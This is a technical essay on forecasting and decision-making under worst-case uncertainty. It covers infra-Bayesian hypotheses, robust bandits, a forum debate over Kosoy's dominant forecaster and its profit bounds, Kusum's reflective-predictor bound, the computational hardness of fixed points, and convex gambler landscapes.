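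*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author with the user name Diffractor, notes that the forecasting paper covers only sequence prediction. To cover decisions, it replaces distributions over sequences with environments that respond to an agent's actions. A hypothesis becomes a set of environments, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst environment in the set. The agent therefore doesn't need a forecast that singles out one environment.

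Updating each environment separately makes these worst-case decisions inconsistent, as it does under minimax regret. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

- In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

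Saying "tails" after tails is clearly best, since it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table compares the two remaining policies before the toss:

| What the agent says after heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" whatever happens. But if it sees heads and updates both environments, each answer then earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers now have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

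Diffractor and Vanessa restore it by recording the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, which contribute 0.5 and 0.25 to the expected reward before the toss. Including these amounts makes the comparison after heads the same as in the table. Their hypotheses therefore contain expected rewards as well as probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) likewise combines a probabilistic part with an offset term.

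Later work applied worst-case reasoning to repeated choices. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy gave each option a convex set of distributions over outcomes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that constrain only the results of one recommended action in each situation. For that action, such a hypothesis sets a minimum for the average sum of the reward and a score for the next state.

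In the version that Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, studied, the learner chooses an option in each round, and an adversary then chooses a distribution from that option's set. The learner sees the outcome and earns a reward that depends on it. An option's value is its lowest expected reward over the set:

$$v(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

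Here $h(x)$ is the set that the true hypothesis $h$ assigns to option $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward if the outcome is $y$. If $V$ is the highest value of any option, the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is $TV$ minus its expected total reward. For a class of linear problems, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner with a regret bound that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

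The learner may never discover the whole true hypothesis, because the adversary might use only some of the distributions that the hypothesis allows. As Kosoy and Pathak point out, this does no harm, since the learner doesn't need to know about distributions that the adversary never uses. But the standard is also modest. Suppose one option's expected reward is between 0.4 and 1, and another's is between 0.5 and 0.6. The second has the better worst case, so $V$ is 0.5. A learner that stays with the second option and earns 0.5 per round has zero regret, even if the adversary would always have given the first option 0.9.

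## How fast the forecaster learns and whether it can be computed

Theorem 1 shows that the forecast converges to every true model on the list, but it doesn't bound how long the forecast takes to get close. The proof also relies on fixed points without giving a way to find them.

### Rob's objection

A critic named Rob made the first complaint about logical induction in an essay. He extended it to Kosoy's paper in a research forum thread about the essay, *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, where he posted as IAFF User 240. His central claim was that domination is too weak a requirement. It depends on whether a gambler's profit is bounded, but not on how large the profit gets or how long the gambler's opportunity stays open.

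Domination implies little about any finite period. A forecaster can make its first million forecasts in any way, then start Kosoy's construction, and still dominate all the gamblers, because their first million bets have a finite total payoff on every sequence.

Rob illustrated the problem with the pooling of gamblers, in which only gamblers 0 to $n$ take part at step $n$. At any given time, all but finitely many gamblers have no influence on the forecast. Every gambler on the list will eventually have some influence, but we can't tell from the list alone whether it does yet. Rob imagined stopping the list of traders in logical induction after an absurdly large number of steps. The guarantees would fail, but prices would be the same as without the stop for longer than anyone will live.

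He compared this with two ways of finding a root of a function. Newton's method follows the tangent line at each guess to the next one. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, the third of which is correct to five decimal places. The other method lists all the fractions in an arbitrary order and tries one per step. It also eventually gets arbitrarily close to the root, but Rob called it "just trolling you by satisfying your technical criteria".

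Alex, another participant, argued that logical induction has a further problem. No computable function can give the number of days after which a sentence's price is within a chosen distance of its limit. With such a function, a program could run logical induction long enough to determine, for each sentence, either that its limiting price isn't 0 or that it isn't 1. The program could then separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, which is known to be impossible.

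### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy answered that logical induction was never meant to be a practical algorithm. She saw it as a proof that certain long-run goals are achievable. Alex's argument applies to formal logic, and she cared more about forecasting.

She also argued that no forecaster could learn every model at a uniform speed. If two models agree until a late date, no earlier observation can distinguish them. For example, suppose that for every $n$ the list contains a model in which bit $n$ is 1 and a model in which bit $n$ is 0. Just before bit $n$ arrives, the forecast is at least 1/2 away from one of these models, and an opponent can choose the bit that makes that model true. So at every step, however late, the forecast can be far from some true model.

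Bayesian forecasters have the same limitation, because how fast they learn depends on the prior weight of the true model. If that model starts with weight $2^{-100}$ and gains one bit per round on its rivals, it needs about 100 rounds to catch up. Kosoy pointed out that the paper by Blackwell and Dubins doesn't analyse convergence rates either.

Kosoy had gamblers enter late only to cover those with unbounded bets. The gamblers for incomplete models have bets of a fixed maximum size, so they could all take part from the start. She thought the root-finding analogy failed because it is trivial that some method converges to a root, while proving that a dominant forecaster exists takes real work. Her second reason, which she admitted was subjective, was that listing all the fractions is contrived in a way that her construction isn't.

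Kosoy agreed that domination alone is too weak, but she expected her construction to have stronger properties than the definition requires and gave one example.

### A limit on each gambler's profit

Give gambler $k$ the weight $w(k)$ and each budget $c$ the weight $\zeta(c)$, and let all the budgeted copies take part from the first step. Suppose that gambler $k$'s possible losses have stayed below $b$ so far. Its profit then has a definite upper limit:

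1. A copy with budget $c$ can lose at most $c$. Counted at their weights, all the copies of all the gamblers can together lose at most $\sum_{j,c} w(j)\,\zeta(c)\,c$.
2. The copies of gambler $k$ with budgets above $b$ have placed exactly the same bets as gambler $k$ itself. Their total weight is $w(k)\sum_{c>b}\zeta(c)$.
3. The pool is never ahead, so these copies can't have won more than the others could lose.

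Dividing by the weight of the copies gives

$$\text{profit of gambler } k \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{j,c} w(j)\,\zeta(c)\,c}{w(k)\sum_{c>b}\zeta(c)}.$$

This is the bound Kosoy stated in the thread. It holds on every sequence and at every step, as long as the gambler's losses have stayed below $b$ until then. (A copy with budget exactly $b$ also places the same bets, so the bound could be slightly lower.)

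Take weights $w(k) = 2^{-(k+1)}$ and $\zeta(c) = 2^{-c}$. The numerator is then $1 \times 2 = 2$ and the denominator is $2^{-(k+1)} \times 2^{-b}$, so the limit is $2^{k+b+2}$. The weights in Kosoy's paper, $1/(k+1)^2$ and $1/c^3$, fall more slowly, which makes a large difference for gamblers far down the list:

| Gambler $k$ | Loss limit $b$ | Profit limit, weights $2^{-(k+1)}$ and $2^{-c}$ | Profit limit, weights in Kosoy's paper |
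|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 0 | 10 | 4,096 | 598 |
| 10 | 1 | 8,192 | 1,620 |
| 10 | 10 | 4,194,304 | 72,356 |
| 100 | 1 | about $10^{31}$ | about 137,000 |

The bound applies to finite times, but these limits allow a bad forecast to last very long. Suppose gambler 10 is the earlier one-bit gambler, whose model gives a 1 a probability of at least 0.7, and the true probability is 0.7 while the forecast is stuck at 0.5. The gambler gains 0.02 per round on average, and the chance that its possible losses ever reach 1 is about one in ten million. At this rate, it takes about 81,000 rounds to reach a profit of 1,620 and about 410,000 to reach 8,192.

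Kosoy compared it to the mistake bounds of online learning, which limit how many errors a learner makes but not when it makes them. Another participant proposed the same standard for logical induction. No single limit can apply to all traders, because a trader can have any number of hard-to-compute facts built in. But a limit can depend on the trader, and the algorithm in *Logical Induction* already provides such a limit through the trader's initial wealth.

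Rob said he would think about Kosoy's bound, but he still thought the order of the gamblers mattered more than domination. He referred to structural risk minimization, a statistical method that chooses among larger and larger classes of models. Any order of the classes would work in the long run, but the method is useful because it starts with the simplest classes, for which small samples are enough.

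Kosoy replied that the order of the gamblers is also a prior, and that one could give shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff did. Rob said he would be interested in results for such an order. I think Rob was right about the definition of domination and Kosoy was right about her construction, since the profit limit comes from the weights and budgets and doesn't follow from domination.

### Kusum's bound for the reflective predictor

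In the same thread, Kosoy guessed at a stronger theorem for the case where the observations are bits and a true model gives a range for the probability that the next bit is 1. She expected a limit, depending on the model's prior weight, on the total amount by which the forecasts ever miss that range. Kusum proved a bound of this kind for a different forecaster.

That forecaster is a version of Solomonoff's predictor with access to a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about randomized programs, such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3. The programs may consult the same oracle, which could lead to contradictions, so the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. The oracle makes it possible to build a mixture $\xi$ that multiplicatively dominates every distribution these programs define and is itself one of those distributions.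 Solomonoff's mixture also belongs to its own class of hypotheses, but no program can compute its forecasts to a guaranteed accuracy. Programs with the oracle can compute $\xi$'s forecasts to a guaranteed accuracy, so they can use them to define new hypotheses in the same class.

Let the model require the probability of a 1 after history $h$ to lie between $l(h)$ and $u(h)$, where a program can compute both bounds. Let $d_t$ be the distance from $\xi$'s forecast at step $t$ to this interval. If the model is true, then

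$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{(K+C)\ln 2}{2},$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

The proof compares $\xi$ with a clipped copy, which gives the same forecast as $\xi$ when that forecast is inside the interval and the nearest endpoint otherwise. A short program with access to $\xi$ can compute the copy, so $\xi$ dominates it too. The copy's total loss is therefore at most $K+C$ bits lower than $\xi$'s.

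But if the model is true, every clip reduces the expected loss. Suppose the interval is 0.7 to 1 and $\xi$ forecasts 0.5, so the copy forecasts 0.7. The copy's average advantage is 0.119 bits if the true probability is 0.7, and 0.363 bits if it is 0.9. If the true probability is 0.6, the model is false and the copy does slightly worse than $\xi$. When the model is true, the average advantage is at least $2d_t^2/\ln 2$ bits, by Pinsker's inequality. These advantages can't add up to more than $K+C$ bits, which gives the theorem.

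We can turn this into a count, because each miss larger than $\varepsilon$ adds more than $\varepsilon^2$ to the sum. For $K+C = 100$, the sum is at most 34.66 on average:

| Size of miss | Greatest expected number of larger misses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 |
| 0.2 | 866 |
| 0.1 | 3,466 |
| 0.01 | 346,574 |

The misses may come at any time. If the model restricts only bits 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, even a few dozen misses could take longer to occur than anyone could wait.

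Kusum extended the theorem to events about the next $m$ bits. The bound is then about $m$ times as large, because the proof splits the forecasts into $m$ groups whose events don't overlap and applies the argument to each group. For $m = 10$ and the same total description length of 100 bits, the expected number of misses above 0.1 is at most about 36,000.

The reflective predictor also passes calibration tests on every sequence. Kusum proved that it can't keep making errors like those of the earlier forecaster, which alternated between forecasts of 1 and 0 and was always wrong but correct on average. For any computable way of weighting rounds by the forecast, the predictor's weighted average error tends to zero if the total weight grows without limit.

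Kusum's bound has the form that Kosoy guessed, with the description length in place of the prior weight. It doesn't settle her guess about her own forecaster, because $\xi$ is a mixture of complete models rather than a market of gamblers. The models are also much narrower than hers, which need not be computable and can restrict the whole future at once. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can revise its answers until they are right, but the program can't detect when it has finished.

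### Why fixed points are expensive

Kosoy's forecaster has to solve a fixed-point problem at every step. For a single bit, it can find the probability quickly by repeatedly halving an interval, but this doesn't work when there are many outcomes. A forecast for the next ten bits assigns probabilities to 1,024 strings. If each probability is a whole percentage, there are about $10^{145}$ possible forecasts, far too many to try one by one.

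A cleverer search may not help in general. Fixed-point problems of this kind are often among the hardest in a class called PPAD, which also includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A solution always exists, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

The difficulty lies in the forecasting task as well as in Kosoy's method. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, studied forecasts that must pass continuous tests of calibration. They proved that if an algorithm could produce such forecasts in time polynomial in both the number of outcomes and the required precision, then randomized algorithms could solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

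Foster and Hart (2022), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, note that deterministic procedures of this type can find fixed points of arbitrary continuous functions. Suppose that after each forecast $p$, the environment draws the outcome from a distribution $f(p)$. If the forecaster keeps returning to forecasts near $p$, the outcomes that follow those forecasts have frequencies near $f(p)$. Calibration then requires $f(p)$ to be close to $p$, so the forecaster has found an approximate fixed point.

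Some weaker goals are easier to reach. In *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), Foster and Hart distinguish procedures that need fixed points from those that need only a minimax solution, which takes polynomial time. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) discusses expected fixed points, which are random choices of $p$ for which the average of $f(p)$ equals the average of $p$. These are easy to compute: an algorithm can start anywhere, apply $f$ many times, and pick one of the visited points at random. If $f$ sends every number below 1/2 to 1 and all others to 0, the points alternate between 0 and 1, so $p$ and $f(p)$ both average 1/2, although $f$ has no fixed point. A stricter version, the convex expected fixed point, is harder to compute. Random forecasts don't suit Kosoy's setting, because the opponent may see the forecast before acting.

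### Gamblers that bet downhill

In *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, Kosoy contrasts dominant forecasting with Bayesian inference, which is efficient for a modest number of efficiently computable hypotheses. Finding a dominant forecast seems intractable even for a modest number of efficient gamblers. But she suggests the gamblers for incomplete models may be an easier special case, because their orders follow the negative gradient of a function.

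Let $g(\mu)$ be the height of the landscape at forecast $\mu$, and let the gambler's contract be $-dg$, the negative of the gradient. If the outcome is $x$, the gambler's payoff is the downhill slope at $\mu$ in the direction of the forecast that is certain of $x$. At the lowest point, no direction leads downhill, so no outcome gives the gambler a profit and the forecast is safe.

The note derives this from an inequality whose direction is wrong for convex functions. The inequality limits the payoff to the function's height at the forecast minus its height at the outcome. For the one-bit gambler at a forecast of 0.5, that limit is 0.005, but the gambler gains 0.05 if the bit is 1. The conclusion still follows from the argument about the lowest point.

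If $g$ is convex, standard methods can find its minimum efficiently, at least when the number of outcomes is manageable. A weighted sum of convex functions is also convex, so the forecaster can add up the landscapes of several gamblers and look for the lowest point of the total. For the market with two gamblers, the total height between 0.4 and 0.7 is

$$g(p) = \tfrac12(0.7-p)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(p-0.4)^2.$$

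| Price $p$ | Gambler A's part | Gambler B's part | Total height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| 0.55 | 0.0113 | 0.0056 | 0.0169 |
| 0.60 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| 0.65 | 0.0013 | 0.0156 | 0.0169 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The minimum is at 0.6, the same price that balanced the orders. The method also works for the earlier gambler that bought $0.7-p_0$ shares in outcome 0 and $0.6-p_1$ shares in outcome 1. Minimizing $\tfrac12(0.7-p_0)^2+\tfrac12(0.6-p_1)^2$ over all forecasts again gives the probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and 0.

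Some gamblers have no such landscape. Suppose a gambler buys $p_1-p_2$ shares in outcome 0, $p_2-p_0$ in outcome 1 and $p_0-p_1$ in outcome 2. In the triangle of forecasts, these orders point around the centre. If they were the downhill slopes of a landscape, someone could walk in a circle, go downhill all the way and return to the starting height, which is impossible.

Convexity also helps when several forecasts are safe. The minimum points of a convex function form a convex set, so any average of two safe forecasts is also safe. Similarly, according to a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, convex gamblers with fixed weights lead to a natural convex set of dominant forecasters. Logical inductors in general do not form a convex set.

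### Whether budgets preserve the landscape

The proof of domination needs budgeted copies of each gambler, which are not covered in the note. The budget operator multiplies a bet by a factor that depends on the current forecast, and this can change how the bet varies with the forecast.

For a single bit, it does no harm. In the third round of the earlier example, gambler A could afford only $0.03/p$ shares, so its order was the smaller of $0.7-p$ and $0.03/p$. Both numbers fall as $p$ rises, so the smaller one does too. An order that never rises with the price is the negative of the slope of a convex function. The same reasoning applies to sellers.

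With three outcomes, there may be no landscape once budgets are applied. Suppose the gambler that buys $0.7-p_0$ shares in outcome 0 and $0.6-p_1$ in outcome 1 has only 0.1 left in its budget. At a forecast of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it would buy 0.4 and 0.3 shares. These cost 0.21, which it would lose if outcome 2 happened, so the operator multiplies the order by $0.1/0.21$.

If the orders were the slopes of some function, a small rise in $p_1$ would have to change the order for outcome 0 at the same rate as a small rise in $p_0$ changes the order for outcome 1, with $p_2$ falling to compensate in both cases. But the rates are 0 and about −0.068. The budgeted gambler's orders are therefore not the slopes of any function, and the forecaster can't find a safe forecast simply by minimizing one.

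### Gamblers that reinvest their winnings

A gambler can avoid this problem by betting in proportion to its wealth, which is already fixed when the forecaster chooses the next forecast. For forecasts of the next bit, combining such gamblers with Kusum's clipping gives a forecaster that learns fast and is computable. This conclusion is a deduction from the two lines of work, and neither paper states it as a theorem.

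Suppose each model on a finite list gives an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1, and that a program can compute the intervals. Gambler $k$ starts with wealth $w_k$, and all the wealth adds up to 1. Let $c_k(p)$ be the forecast $p$ clipped to model $k$'s interval. The gambler bets so that its wealth $W_k$ is multiplied by $c_k(p)/p$ if the bit is 1, and by $(1-c_k(p))/(1-p)$ if it is 0. The forecaster chooses the price that satisfies

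$$p = \sum_k W_k\,c_k(p).$$

At this price, the total wealth stays at 1 whichever bit comes. The price also minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances $\sum_k W_k\,\text{dist}(p, I_k)^2$, where $I_k$ is model $k$'s interval, so a computer can find it by repeated halving. (Including a fair coin on the list keeps the price away from 0 and 1, where the bets would be undefined.)

No gambler can ever own more than the total, so gambler $k$'s wealth can grow by a factor of at most $1/w_k$. If its model is true, Kusum's calculation shows that the natural logarithm of its wealth rises by at least $2d_t^2$ on average in each round. Therefore

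$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{w_k}.$$

With $w_k = 2^{-K}$, this is Kusum's bound without the constant $C$, and it needs no oracle. With an oracle, a single predictor can cover all computable intervals. No program can list exactly the programs that compute valid bounds for every history, so a forecaster without an oracle must be given a list.

Reinvesting makes a large difference to the speed. Let the two models say that a 1 has a probability of at least 0.7 (A) and at most 0.4 (B). Give A two thirds of the wealth, so that the first price is 0.6, and let every bit be 0:

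| Zeros so far | A's share of the wealth | Forecast for a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.418 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.401 |

In the earlier market with a copy for every budget, the price would still be 0.6 after ten zeros, because A would have lost only 0.6 units and none of its copies would have run out of money.

The same approach works when each observation comes from a larger finite set. Each gambler uses the member of its model closest to the forecast in relative entropy, instead of clipping the forecast. Relative entropy is the measure of expected extra loss in Kusum's proof. The forecast then minimizes a weighted sum of these relative entropies, which is a convex function.

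This handles the rule that each observation, a number from 0 to 3, is odd, which the sleeping experts couldn't learn. Suppose the rule starts with the same wealth as its earlier rival, which gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 2 a probability of 0.4. The first forecast is then 0.8 for 3 and 0.2 for 2. Each time a 3 appears, the rule's wealth grows by a factor of 5/3 relative to the rival's. After ten 3s, the forecast probability of an even number is about 0.0024, whereas the sleeping experts' stayed near 0.4.

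A forecast for the next 20 bits has more than a million probabilities, and each further bit doubles that number. As forecasts get longer, even an easy minimization soon becomes impractical unless the forecast can be written in a more compact form.
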